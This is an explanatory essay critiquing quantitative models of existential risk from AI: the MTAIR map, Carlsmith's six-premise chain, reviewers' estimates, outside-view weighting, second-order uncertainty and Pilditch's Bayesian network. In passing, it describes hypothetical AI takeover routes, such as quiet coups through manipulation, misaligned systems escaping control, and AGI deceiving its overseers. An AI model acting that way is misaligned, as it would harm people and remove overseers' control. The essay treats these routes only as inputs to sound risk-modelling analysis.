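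Competition between developers weakens the link between agency and takeoff speed, because developers would have strong reasons to tell their systems to do the research that an agent might start on its own. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* allows for high-level intelligence that is distributed and non-agentic, and a collection of such systems could also automate AI research. Agency would matter more to whether people could stop the process once they wanted to than to takeoff speed.

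Agency has a clearer role elsewhere in the map. Together with the instrumental convergence thesis, it affects whether HLMI seeks influence. This in turn affects how easily people notice misbehaviour and whether a leading project uses its advantage. Even if HLMI were aligned with the project's members, they could order it to use that advantage.

### Simplifications in the modules

The arrows depend on the assumption that AI becomes more intelligent, more capable and more economically useful along a single scale. Martin and Eth doubt this. In their example, ten times more computing power raises a language model's accuracy from 99% to 99.9%, with no break in the trend, yet the new model can plan a year ahead instead of a day. This is a large jump in usefulness but not in accuracy, so two people who expect exactly the same system could give opposite answers to the discontinuity question.

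The failure-mode modules are also more binary than Cottier, Eth and Martin thought justified. The modules leave out recovery from a temporary loss of control, and worlds in which some HLMI systems are aligned and others are not. When the team tried to map the disagreement over highly reliable agent designs, a research programme of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, it found that participants in the debate did not agree on what the disagreement was, so it used a simple placeholder.

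### The 2021 map in 2026

Later progress has shown that human-level scores on the benchmarks of 2021 do not amount to HLMI, a question the map had left open. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the best language models of 2019 were barely coherent, and that those of early 2023 did little better than chance on difficult science questions that later models answered better than PhD-level experts. AI still falls short of HLMI, which would require it to do almost all of the information-processing work that people do. The team had planned to give extrapolation from benchmarks more weight if such scores did represent HLMI, so that reason for relying on it no longer applies.

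The same progress makes deep learning a much stronger candidate for the first route to HLMI than it was in 2021, when the team cited GPT-3 as disputed evidence. It does not show that improvements are easy, because developers also spent far more money and used far more computing power. The team made the same point about human evolution, arguing that a rapid rise in intelligence is weaker evidence of easy improvements if selection for intelligence also increased.

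One of the team's methods for estimating when HLMI will arrive now looks badly incomplete. It treats HLMI as one of a class of ambitious scientific projects and puts its chance of arriving in a given year at 1/(Y + 44), where Y is the number of years since 1956. The illustrative figures are 0.91% for 2022 and 0.87% for 2027. The estimate falls every year that HLMI does not arrive, however much AI improves. The team meant to combine this method with others, but anyone updating the map would have to reconsider the method's weight.

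Two other nodes need new definitions. Cottier treated a training task as either generic, like predicting the next word, or specific to one domain, but developers now commonly train a system on a generic task and then on domain-specific ones. People also now build systems that plan and act, since companies sell AI agents that carry out long tasks, but this doesn't settle whether HLMI will pursue one goal above all others, the question in the unfinished agency module.

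The map also mostly leaves out the effects of AI that falls short of HLMI. It includes a possible boost to AI research, but not the effect on economic growth. Tom Davidson's later model, in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, measures takeoff from the point where AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to the point where it could do all of them. Davidson's best guess is that getting from the first point to the second takes 10,000 times more effective computing power, which also counts better algorithms. Including the work that AI systems do before full automation makes its expected date earlier. In this model too, higher requirements for full automation affect both the date and the length of takeoff, because they delay the end point and, if the 20% point doesn't move, lengthen takeoff.

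The questions about motives are the least outdated. Thorstad was still disputing instrumental convergence in 2026. Better test results cannot establish whether a system contains a learned optimiser, because that depends on how the system works internally.

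## Turning premises and expert estimates into one probability

The MTAIR team's 2023 risk calculation leaves out most of these dependencies. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023) presents it as an interactive Analytica model with about 150 objects. The core is a chain model, which multiplies the probabilities of a series of premises, each conditional on those before it. The team took the premises from Carlsmith's argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) rather than from its own map. The rest of the model adds other people's estimates and more general reasons for doubt, then combines everything into one probability.

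The builders of the 2023 model hoped it would get people to discuss particular assumptions instead of taking sides. Their precedent was a long dispute over old oil platforms off Santa Barbara, in which 20 of 22 organisations agreed on a plan after working with a model. But those organisations had to choose what to do with the platforms, while the 2023 model only estimates a risk.

### Multiplying the premises

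The argument concerns APS systems, meaning AI with advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness. The model's inputs are the probabilities of the six premises, in order: feasibility by 2070, strong incentives, the difficulty of alignment, high-impact power-seeking (say, more than $1 trillion of damage), humanity's permanent loss of power, and existential catastrophe. Carlsmith's estimates give

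0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 5%.

In May 2022 he raised his overall figure to more than 10%, but the model uses the original six numbers.

On the opening screen, users set a slider for each premise and see the running product after each stage. The settings in the builders' example give 0.37%. The calculation doesn't use the date, so a user who wants an estimate for 2100 instead of 2070 has to set the sliders higher. That user can still average the result with other people's estimates in the model, even though theirs are for 2070.

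The questions are hard to answer because each input is conditional on the earlier ones. For the fifth, a user has to imagine a world in which AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, and work out what else would be true. Carlsmith warns that people may not adjust enough for the earlier premises. They may also be reluctant to call any premise nearly certain, in which case a longer list of premises produces a lower final probability. A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises is false. For example, somebody might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

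As a check, he condensed the argument into three premises with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. This is only weak evidence that the number of premises doesn't matter, because he admits he was already used to thinking in terms of six.

### The reviewers' estimates

Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that employed Carlsmith, asked other researchers to review his report and estimate the same probabilities. Nine of the 12 published reviews in this group give a number for every premise.

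| Premise | Carlsmith | Lowest reviewer | Median reviewer | Highest reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible | 65% | 25% | 65% | 90% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 20% | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 0.1% | 65% | 80% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 10% | 63% | 90% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 0.5% | 50% | 95% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% | 90% | 98% |
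| Product of one person's answers | 5% | 0.00002% | 3.5% | 44% |

The builders give the reviewers' median as 9.15%, but the median of the nine reviewers' products is 3.5%. They probably took the median answer to each question and multiplied the six medians, which gives 9.6% for these nine reviewers. The two methods differ because reviewers who consider the risk low tend to doubt different premises from one another. For example, an anonymous software engineer gave 90% to the first premise and 80% to the third, but only 10% to high-impact failures, for a total of about 2%. Taking the median for each premise discards that 10% answer, which is what made this reviewer's total so low.

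Users can also give each reviewer a weight, alongside their own estimates. A plain average of the nine products is 11%, and nearly three quarters of it comes from two people, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. An average of probabilities is sensitive to its highest members in a way that a median is not, so the choice between them matters as much as most of the sliders. (The model can also replace each estimate with a distribution.)

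The model shows a null instead of a probability for some reviewers, because they were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's way of dividing the question. Nate Soares, for example, used three premises instead of six and put the risk at more than 77%, the highest figure in the group. The other two incomplete reviews give overall risks of 2% and less than 0.001%, so leaving out all three happens to make little difference to the median. But a model that accepts estimates in only one form will exclude people who object to that form, and including them properly requires a different graph.

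Even a complete set of answers may not capture a reviewer's view. Kokotajlo's six numbers multiply to 44%, but he gave an overall estimate of 65%, which the model has no input for. He may have had in mind catastrophes that the premises don't cover, or he may have found the separate numbers too low once he saw their product.

### Adding an outside view

Carlsmith's chain is an inside view, which is a prediction from a detailed picture of how something works. An outside view assumes that it will go roughly as similar things have gone. *Model Combination and Adjustment* gives the example of estimating how long a project will take. Someone using an inside view divides the project into steps and estimates the time for each, while someone using an outside view looks up how long similar projects took.

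The builders discuss five considerations for the outside view. One is the analogy that humans displaced other species, so a more intelligent "second species" might displace humans. Another is whether this century is likely to be the most important in history. The other three are the track records of arguments about existential risk, of futurism in general, and of predictions that a technology would transform society. All five appear in the diagram as undefined nodes with dashed arrows. They are reminders of what to think about and do not enter the calculation directly. The user then chooses credences between 0 (no risk) and 1 (certain catastrophe).

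Further weights combine these credences into one outside-view estimate, and a last one compares that estimate with the chain. The builders fixed the outside view's weight at 1, so a weight of 3 on the chain makes it count three times as much. If the model takes an ordinary weighted average, then for a chain with weight w

final estimate = (w × inside view + outside view) / (w + 1).

With 9.15% for the inside view and an invented 1% for the outside view, a weight of 3 on the inside view gives 7.1% and a weight of 1 gives 5.1%. Even if the outside view were zero, the answer would still be three quarters of the inside estimate in the first case and half of it in the second. Someone who thinks arguments of this kind are almost always wrong can therefore express this only by giving the chain a very small weight.

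### What the weights could mean

"Three times as much" could refer to the chance that the argument is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examined safety calculations for particle colliders, and pointed out that such a calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on condition that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the soundness of the argument, then

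P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

In one example, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's estimate.

In the MTAIR model, a weight of 3 would mean a 75% chance that the chain is sound, and the outside view would have to be the probability of catastrophe if the chain is unsound. Ord and colleagues use "sound" to mean that the theory and model are adequate and the calculation is correct. For the chain, this would roughly require the premises to cover the important routes to catastrophe and have reasonable probabilities. Soundness in logic would instead require all six premises to be true, which would make catastrophe certain. Allowing for a flawed argument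 could raise or lower a 5% estimate, but nearly always raises an estimate of one in a billion.

However, users of the model estimate how strongly the outside-view considerations support a catastrophe *by themselves*, not how likely a catastrophe would be if Carlsmith's argument were flawed. For example, someone might think that the record of past warnings suggests a 1% risk, but that the risk would be only 0.1% if the argument were flawed. The formula should use the 0.1% estimate.

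The weights could instead express trust in two forecasters, which would fit the team's stated aim of treating conflicting models as competing "experts". Averaging is reasonable when experts interpret the same evidence differently, but not when each knows something the other doesn't. Suppose an event's probability starts at 50%, and two experts have independent pieces of evidence that would each raise it to 80%. The average is 80%, but someone with both pieces of evidence should put the probability at 94%.

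The considerations also belong in different parts of the calculation. A judgement about how rarely centuries are decisive is a starting probability, which a user should update on Carlsmith's evidence rather than average with his conclusion. The track records mostly show how often arguments like his fail, so they are evidence about the weight in the formula from Ord and colleagues.

Choosing the similar cases is also a problem. *Multitudinous outside views*, an essay by MTAIR's David Manheim, argues that any choice of comparison depends on a model of the world. To predict how long Kim Jong Un will live, a forecaster could look at North Korean men of his age, at his relatives, or at dictators of small nuclear powers. Manheim suggests that for AI, Robin Hanson might choose supposedly game-changing technologies that had not yet attracted much investment, while Eliezer Yudkowsky might choose a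 sped-up version of the evolution of intelligence. A reply beneath the essay calls weighting the comparisons better than nothing but not the right answer, since a useful model should first determine which past data matter. For instance, someone who models a share price as a random walk will look up how much the price has fluctuated, not what it used to be.

### When the same evidence counts twice

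Carlsmith suspected that visions of the future as specific as his are generally wrong, and he knew that most of the people he discussed AI risk with were worried about it. He tried to "hazily incorporate" such outside-view doubts into his six probabilities. Averaging his 5% with an outside view based on the poor record of futurism therefore discounts it twice for the same reason. He doesn't give the size of his discount, so readers can't remove it before averaging.

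Double counting can also push the estimate up. As background, Carlsmith's report discusses the second-species analogy, including the argument that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent. He finds it suggestive but "far from airtight". A user impressed by the analogy may choose both higher numbers for the chain and a higher outside-view credence because of it.

"Sleepwalk bias", the tendency to underestimate how much people will do to prevent a disaster they can see coming, raises a similar difficulty. The builders treat it as a reason to be wary of predictions of extinction, but Carlsmith already gives high-impact failures a 35% chance of not happening, partly because he expects smaller accidents to serve as warnings. A further correction makes sense only for someone who thinks he underrated the response, and lowering the fourth input would be a clearer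 way to make it. Reviewers could prevent much of the double counting by leaving all general doubts of this kind out of their estimates.

### The PIBBSS workshop

One of the model's builders discussed it with fellows of PIBBSS, a programme that brings researchers from other fields into AI safety, and summarised the discussion in a comment on *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*. Most of the criticism was about the premises.

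Participants considered several ways AI might take over and found that "$1 trillion of damage" was an unnatural intermediate step in some of them. A system that seems aligned might gain power legally because people keep delegating decisions to it, or it might carry out a quiet coup through manipulation and economic pressure, without causing a visible disaster first in either case. A user who expects a quiet coup could therefore give the fourth premise a low probability and get a low estimate of overall risk, despite thinking a takeover likely. Participants also wondered whether money spent on defence should count towards the trillion.

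Several participants wanted to split the alignment premise into one about how likely somebody is to build misaligned APS systems and another about how hard it is to build aligned ones. The current premise compares two difficulties, and it can be true in a world where careful developers have aligned systems and reckless competitors don't. Participants added that the model doesn't make clear that developers' ability to detect misalignment affects what they deploy.

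As a result, the probability of each later premise is an average over very different worlds. In some, aligned systems already help with defence. In others, early accidents have led to a strong response, or a misaligned system improves too fast for anyone to respond, or takeoff is slow but every system is misaligned. To answer the fourth question, a user has to estimate the chance of great damage in each world and weight it by how likely that world is, and then has to change those weights to answer the fifth.

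An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose aligned defenders exist in half of the worlds that satisfy the first three premises. Great damage has a 20% chance in the worlds with defenders and an 80% chance in those without, so the fourth input should be 50%. Of the worlds where the damage happens, 80% have no defenders. If humanity then loses power in 10% of the defended worlds and 70% of the undefended ones, the fifth input should be 58%. A user who still assumes that half of the worlds have defenders will answer 40%, and the product of the two inputs will be 20% instead of 29%. In a Bayesian network with a node for aligned defenders, the software would make this adjustment.

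The first premise is about APS systems, but most published forecasts are about AGI, often defined by performance on tests, and participants saw no easy way to convert one into the other. An AI could match people at every task that takes less than a minute of thought and still lack nearly all the abilities needed to take power. Participants also noted that the chain leaves out catastrophes that don't involve power-seeking AI, such as those caused by rapid social or technological change, so its final probability is not the total risk from AI.

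Participants recommended giving the outside view the same weight as the chain, which was more than the model gave it by default. They pointed out that financial markets in 2023 did not seem to expect transformative AI soon, and that few people outside the field had examined the arguments closely. Both are reasons to trust the chain less, but neither implies that the two weights should be equal.

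## Uncertainty about the probabilities themselves

Because Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed so widely, the 2023 model lets users replace each probability with a distribution over its possible values. This is second-order uncertainty, or "meta-uncertainty" in the model's terminology. Adding it to Carlsmith's six probabilities lowered the median risk from 5% to about 0.75%. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), an essay by the health economist Alex Bates, had already reached 1.6% by a similar calculation. Both low figures depend on which summary of the distribution one reads, and the probability of catastrophe hardly changes.

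### From one number to a curve

A normal distribution centred on 80% would extend past 100%, so the builders first convert each probability p to its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value. On this scale 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes about 1.4 and 99% becomes about 4.6. They put a normal distribution over the log-odds and convert it back to probabilities. The result is a logit-normal distribution, which always stays between 0% and 100%. Its median is the median answer of the reviewers the user has selected, and its width on the log-odds scale matches the spread of the reviewers' answers. Users can also put a curve of the same width around one person's answer, including their own.

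A single extreme answer can make the curve very wide. On the alignment premise, the nine complete reviews have a median of 65%, and their log-odds have a standard deviation of about 2.6, so the middle two thirds of the fitted curve runs from about 12% to 96%. Without Thorstad's answer of 0.1%, it would run from about 42% to 85%.

Analytica then runs a Monte Carlo simulation. In each run, it draws one value from each of the six curves in the chain and multiplies them to get a probability of catastrophe; it doesn't simulate whether a catastrophe happens. Anyone who wants a single number has to take either the mean of these probabilities or their median, which has half of them above it and half below.

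### Why the median falls

The builders gradually widened the six curves while keeping Carlsmith's numbers as their medians. The median of the product fell to about 0.75% and was still falling at the widest setting they plotted. Eventually even the 75th percentile fell. Taken at face value, this would mean that research into the risk makes the world more dangerous by reducing uncertainty.

For example, suppose each of two premises is equally likely to deserve a probability of 0.1 or 0.9, independently of the other. The four equally likely products are 0.01, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.81. Their median is 0.09, but their mean is 0.25, the same as the product when each premise has a probability of 0.5. A low value for either premise makes the product small, because the other probability can't exceed 1. Low products are therefore more common than high ones, but the high ones are much further from the median.

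The mean is the number to use for a bet or a decision. If a coin toss set each premise's probability and events then took their course, catastrophe would follow in 25% of cases, not 9%. The general rule for two uncertain probabilities x and y is

E[xy] = E[x] E[y] + cov(x, y)

where E is the mean and cov is the covariance, which is positive if x and y tend to be high together. For independent inputs the covariance is zero, so widening the distributions leaves the mean of the product unchanged as long as each input keeps its own mean.

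In the Analytica model the mean falls very slightly because the builders held the medians of the inputs fixed instead of their means. Widening a logit-normal distribution around a fixed median pulls its mean towards 50%. Four of Carlsmith's six probabilities are above 50%, so the means of those four fall.

If the probabilities of the two premises in the example are always equal, their product is either 0.01 or 0.81, with a mean of 0.41. The arithmetic is the same as for two premises with a shared parent. The builders acknowledge that the covariances between Carlsmith's premises are probably not zero, but their model cannot represent them. The model's mean therefore stays the same as the curves widen, but it may be wrong.

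### When survival is the conjunction

Second-order uncertainty can just as easily make the risk look higher. Suppose that catastrophe happens unless two safeguards both hold, and that each safeguard is equally likely to have a 10% or a 90% chance of holding. The probability of catastrophe is one minus the product of the safeguards' chances of holding, so the four cases are 0.99, 0.91, 0.91 and 0.19. The mean is 0.75, the same as if each safeguard had a 50% chance, but the median is 0.91.

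The builders call this a framing effect, but it depends on beliefs about the world, not on how the premises are worded. If Carlsmith's fourth premise became "there will be no high-impact failures", with a probability of 35% instead of 65%, every run of the simulation would give the same risk as before. The median moves in the other direction only for someone who believes that the failure of any one safeguard is enough for catastrophe. Soares, for example, lists several things that he thinks must all go right. In the two examples, that difference in belief takes the mean from 0.25 to 0.75 before anyone adds second-order uncertainty.

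### The Fermi paradox

Bates took the method from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who applied it to the Fermi paradox in 2018. The paradox is that our galaxy has so many stars that other civilisations seem almost certain to exist, yet nobody has detected one. People usually estimate the number of detectable civilisations with the Drake equation, which multiplies factors such as the rate at which stars form and the fraction of habitable planets where life begins.

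Lumina, the company that makes Analytica, retells a simplified version. Suppose the probability that a star has a civilisation is the product of nine factors, each exactly 0.1. That probability is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is practically zero. Now suppose each factor could equally well be anything from 0 to 0.2. The expected number is still about 100, but the chance that there are none rises to 21%.

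Lumina also rebuilt the full model. With a single middle value for each factor, one version gives 2,000 civilisations and practically no chance that we are alone. Using the full distributions instead gives a mean of 27.8 million, a median of 1.8 and a 48% chance of fewer than one, compared with the 52% that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had reported. Lumina thought their range for the origin of life was implausibly wide, but two less extreme assumptions still gave a 17% and a 23% chance of fewer than one civilisation.

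Uncertainty has a real effect here, because the question is how much of the distribution lies below one civilisation. Scott Alexander's *SSC Journal Club* (2018) illustrates this with a God who flips a coin and creates 10 billion alien civilisations on heads and none on tails. The mean is 5 billion, but finding none would not be surprising.

The number of civilisations is a fact about the galaxy, and its mean can be far from every plausible value. With a probability of catastrophe, however, the mean of the possible risks is itself the risk. If a coin toss determined whether the risk was 3% or 33%, the risk before the toss would be 18%. The question that corresponds to the Fermi paradox is how likely it is that better information would lead us to a risk below some threshold, which is useful to know but is separate from how likely catastrophe is.

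### Bates's 1.6%

Bates was writing for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that had said a risk as low as 3% would substantially change its plans. The contest question assumed that somebody builds AGI and concerned only catastrophes from AI out of human control, so Bates adapted Carlsmith's premises to fit. He then put them to 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. A spreadsheet picked one respondent's answer to each question at random and multiplied the answers together, repeating the process 5,000 times. Just over half of the results were below 3%.

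Bates got the headline figure of 1.6% by averaging the log-odds of the 5,000 results and converting the average back to a probability. This is the geometric mean of the odds, which some forecasters recommend for pooling different people's estimates. But Bates also treats the results as possible worlds we might live in, and the overall probability across possible worlds is the ordinary mean. About 5% of the results were risks of 50% or more, so under that interpretation those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points, which is more than the headline figure.

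Readers raised this objection, and Bates answered with further calculations from the survey. These calculations and the essay's own figures show how much the result depends on the method. In the table, "pooled" means combined by the geometric mean of the odds.

| Calculation | Risk |
|---|---|
| Direct answers about the overall risk, pooled | 23.2% |
| Answers to each question pooled, then multiplied | 18.7% |
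| Mean answer to each question, then multiplied | 9.74% |
| Random combinations of answers, ordinary mean | 9.65% |
| Each respondent's own answers multiplied, then pooled | 2.3% |
| Random combinations of answers, pooled | 1.6% |

With ordinary means throughout, Bates's figure is 9.74% without the simulation and 9.65% with it, a small difference that Bates attributes to missing answers. The simulation therefore did not change the mean, as the formula for independent inputs predicts, but Bates presents the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% as the effect of taking uncertainty seriously. The pooled figure is also sensitive to a few very low answers, and rose to about 7% when Bates removed the lowest tenth of answers.

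The gap between 23.2% and 2.3% is a different problem, since both figures come from the same people and the same pooling method. As with Kokotajlo's review, the chain may not capture everything the respondents had in mind, and the 1.6% is much lower than their direct estimates.

Bates cared more about the distribution than about any single summary of it, and compared the situation to buying a house with a 10% annual chance of fire. Suppose the buyer learns that houses wired by one electrician have a 50% chance of fire each year and all others have a 1% chance. It then makes sense to find out who wired the house, because it needs new wiring if that electrician did the work and no special precautions otherwise. Similarly, Bates recommended finding out whether AI risk is high or low, especially whether people could contain a misbehaving system, instead of preparing for a middling risk that may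 not exist.

Second-order uncertainty is worth tracking because a wide distribution can indicate how far new evidence might move an estimate. But the survey doesn't measure how much of a respondent's uncertainty research could resolve. Two respondents might both give a premise 50%, one because its truth depends on something nobody can learn in advance, and the other because alignment will turn out to be either very easy or very hard and research could reveal which. The spread in the simulation comes from disagreement between respondents, not from what any of them thinks research could discover.

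Bates also warns that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". In Bates's example, whole brain emulation might make both AGI feasible and alignment easy, so the two answers shouldn't vary independently. The survey answers show some correlation. Of the ten respondents who gave at least one answer below 10%, five gave one, two gave two, two gave three and one gave four, which is more clustering than Bates would expect by chance. Bates does not think the correlation is enough to overturn the general pattern.

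### The reviewers' median of 1%

Correlation might also explain a discrepancy in the 2023 model. The builders report a median risk of 9.15% among Carlsmith's reviewers, but the distribution they fit to the reviewers' answers has a median of about 1%. The model samples each premise separately, whereas a reviewer who gives one premise a high or low probability often does the same for others. Kokotajlo, for instance, gave at least 75% to all six premises, and Thorstad gave less than 1% to two.

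Separate sampling cannot be the main reason for the fall from 9.15% to 1%, because in the nine complete reviews it halves the mean but barely changes the median. Multiplying each reviewer's own answers together gives nine products with a median of 3.5% and a mean of 11.2%. Mixing the answers freely, so that one combination might pair Kokotajlo's view of timelines with Thorstad's view of alignment, gives 531,441 equally likely combinations with a median of about 3% and a mean of 5.6%.

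Most of the gap, from about 9% to about 3%, probably exists because 9.15% is the product of the median answers rather than the median of the reviewers' products. The shape of the logit-normal curve adds little, since curves fitted to the same nine reviews also give a median of roughly 3%. The rest of the fall might come from how the model handles incomplete reviews. These explanations are inferred from the reviewers' published answers and don't come from the model's builders.

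Separate sampling distorts the top of the distribution much more. The builders read their curve as showing that about 5% of experts put the risk above 27%, but two of the nine complete reviews (22%), Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, do so. A product that high requires high answers to all six questions, which a random mix of several people's answers seldom contains. Because those two reviews also contribute most of the mean, separate sampling roughly halves the estimate for anyone who accepts the chain and trusts the nine reviewers equally.

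## A complete network with every table filled in

Bates put distributions around a chain of premises, and Toby Pilditch, writing for the same Future Fund contest in 2022, put them around a Bayesian network. After the toy example about feasibility and incentive, his essay *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration* builds a model with 11 yes-or-no nodes and a number in every cell of every table. Pilditch puts the probability that a misaligned AGI causes an existential catastrophe at 1.68% by 2070 and 6.53% by 2100. He published the code, so anyone can change an entry and rerun the model. The network is small enough that a reader can work out the 2070 figure by hand and see which entries it depends on.

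### Eleven nodes

Five of the nodes are roots. Their probabilities for 2070 are:

- Feasibility, 65%. The computing power and money needed for an AGI are available.
- Design, 65%. Somebody has a workable design, including the agentic planning and strategic awareness that Carlsmith describes.
- Susceptibility, 20%. The setting in which people install the AGI, such as a military or commercial network, has enough "levers" for it to cause an existential catastrophe.
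- Blindness, 40%. The people installing the AGI don't understand that setting well enough to recognise misuse or loss of control.
- Opacity, 50%. They can't recognise the dangerous features of the AGI itself.

The network calculates the probabilities of the other six nodes. Pilditch borrowed most of their grouping from research on how people reason about guilt in a criminal case. The AGI's means is enough power to cause a catastrophe, its motive is a misaligned goal, and its opportunity is the ability to escape human control. Pilditch adds a node for whether anyone builds the AGI, because it doesn't exist yet. Another node covers whether people have an incentive to build and deploy it, because it needs human help at first. The last node is the catastrophe, which requires means, motive, opportunity and a completed AGI. The catastrophe doesn't strictly require an incentive, but it is much less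 likely without one.

Without assumptions about structure, 11 yes-or-no nodes would need 2,047 probabilities. Pilditch's graph needs 73, with 5 for the roots and 68 for the tables of the inferred nodes.

### Two of the tables

The table for a misaligned goal has two parents, design and blindness.

| Workable design? | Installers blind to the setting? | Probability of a misaligned goal |
|---|---|---|
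| Yes | Yes | 80% |
| Yes | No | 60% |
| No | Yes | 0% |
| No | No | 0% |

Pilditch reasons that installers who know the setting well might redefine goals or learn from earlier partial failures, but that the design matters more. The table for escaping control has the same parents and numbers.

The incentive node requires the most judgements. Its four parents are opacity, the misaligned goal, the ability to escape control and sufficient power, so its table has 16 rows. In the eight rows where the AGI is opaque, the probability of the incentive is always 80%, because nobody knows about the dangers. The other eight rows, where the AGI is not opaque, are as follows.

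| Misaligned goal? | Can escape control? | Incentive if it has the power for a catastrophe | Incentive if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1% | 1% |
| Yes | No | 60% | 70% |
| No | Yes | 30% | 70% |
| No | No | 70% | 80% |

Pilditch gives a visibly misaligned and uncontrollable AGI 1% because it is useless to its owner, however powerful it is. A misaligned AGI that people can still control might be worth having. Carlsmith's chain has no counterpart to this table. His premises come in a fixed order, with incentives before alignment, so his figure for incentives can't depend on whether the systems turn out to be misaligned and whether anyone notices.

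The incentive then affects the result twice. If feasibility and design are in place, developers complete the AGI with probability 95% if there is an incentive and 50% if there isn't, since they might still finish it out of rivalry or curiosity. If the AGI exists and has means, motive and opportunity, a catastrophe follows with probability 95% if people want to deploy it and 10% if they don't. The 10% allows for accidental release, deception by the AGI, and malicious users.

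### Ten thousand draws a year

Pilditch ran the network inside a simulation with two loops. The outer loop steps through the years, raising all five root probabilities in a straight line towards their 2070 values and at about the same rate afterwards, while the other tables stay fixed. The inner loop runs 10,000 times for each year. Each run draws a value for every uncertain entry from a distribution around its central value, enters the values in the network, and records the probability of every node. As in the MTAIR team's simulation, each run yields a probability of catastrophe.

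The root probabilities for 2070 have a standard deviation of 14.16 percentage points. Most of the uncertain table entries have a standard deviation of 10 points, though for those near 0% or 100% it is usually 5. Entries that follow from logic, such as the zeros in the first table, don't vary.

| | By 2070 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody builds an AGI | 31.55% (± 10.02) | 58.12% (± 11.63) |
| Misaligned AGI causes an existential catastrophe | 1.68% (± 1.25) | 6.53% (± 4.32) |
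| The same, given that somebody has built an AGI | 5.32% (± 3.42) | 11.22% (± 6.86) |

The figures after ± are one standard deviation of the 10,000 results. They measure how much the answer varies when the inputs vary by the amounts Pilditch chose, and don't cover the possibility that the network is missing an arrow. Susceptibility probably contributes most of the spread in the 2070 risk. The risk is proportional to both susceptibility and the 65% probability, and a standard deviation of 14 points is seven tenths of susceptibility's 20% but only about a fifth of 65%.

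Pilditch notes that Bates had reached a very similar estimate by another method, but the resemblance is mostly a coincidence. Bates assumed that somebody builds AGI and pooled the results by the geometric mean of the odds to get 1.6%, whereas Pilditch's 1.68% includes the chance that nobody builds it. The most comparable figures from the two models are Pilditch's 5.32% and the 9.65% that Bates's simulation gives with an arithmetic mean.

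### The 2070 figure by hand

With every input at its central value, the probability of catastrophe by 2070 is

0.65 × 0.65 × 0.2 × 0.472 × 0.395 ≈ 1.6%.

The first two factors are feasibility and design, both of which are needed to build an AGI. The third is susceptibility. Pilditch assumes that a workable design in a susceptible setting always has enough power for a catastrophe, so the power node adds no further factor.

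The 0.472 is the probability that the AGI has a misaligned goal *and* can escape control, given a workable design. If the installers are blind to their setting, each has a probability of 80%, and if they aren't, each has a probability of 60%. The two are independent once blindness is settled, so

0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.256 + 0.216 = 0.472.

Blindness is a common cause of misalignment and escape, so the calculation has to treat the cases with and without blindness separately. Misalignment and escape each have an overall probability of 68%. Multiplying the two gives 46.2%, which is only slightly too low for the probability of both, because blindness changes each probability by just 20 percentage points.

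The 0.395 combines the incentive, the build and the final step. An AGI that has reached this point in the calculation is misaligned, uncontrollable and powerful, so only two of the 16 rows in the incentive table apply: 80% if the dangers are hidden and 1% if they are visible. Opacity has a probability of 50%, so the incentive averages 40.5%. The last factor is then

0.405 × 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.595 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.366 + 0.030 ≈ 0.395.

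The first term covers worlds where people want the AGI, build it and suffer the catastrophe. The second covers worlds where they don't want it but somebody builds it anyway.

The exact product is 1.58%, a tenth of a percentage point below Pilditch's simulated figure. Sampling noise can't explain the gap, because with 10,000 draws the standard error is only about 0.01 points. The gap more likely arises because probabilities can't go below zero, so a distribution centred on 20% with a standard deviation of 14 points loses part of its lower tail, which raises its average. Otherwise the simulation gives almost the same answer as the central values, as the rule for independent inputs predicts.

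Blindness is a weak common cause, but design is a strong one. It is a parent of the power, misalignment, escape and build nodes. Multiplying the overall probabilities of these nodes as if they were independent, with the average incentive for the last step, gives about 0.5%, a third of the right answer. Ignoring structure makes the risk look too low here, whereas Pilditch warns that it leads to overconfidence.

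The risk of catastrophe given that somebody has built an AGI also follows from the table of results. A catastrophe requires that somebody build an AGI, so this risk is the probability of catastrophe divided by the probability that somebody builds one, or 1.68% / 31.55% = 5.32%. The central values give 4.9%. This is higher than the 3.7% risk given only that an AGI is feasible and someone has a design, because in that case there is still about a 24% chance that nobody builds it. Learning that somebody has built an AGI also raises the probability of opacity from 50% to about 56%, because people are more likely to complete an AGI when they can't see its dangers.

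### Changing one input at a time

The hand calculation makes it easy to change one assumption at a time. All the figures below use central values, so they are comparable to 1.6% and 4.9%, not to the simulated results.

| Change | Risk by 2070 | Risk given that somebody builds an AGI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 4.9% |
| Incentive always 80% | 2.9% | 8.0% |
| Dangers always visible | 0.2% | 0.8% |
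| Feasibility and design certain | 3.7% | 4.9% |
| Susceptibility 50% | 3.9% | 12.4% |
| Susceptibility certain | 7.9% | 25.2% |
| No blindness | 1.2% | 3.7% |
| Blindness certain | 2.1% | 6.9% |

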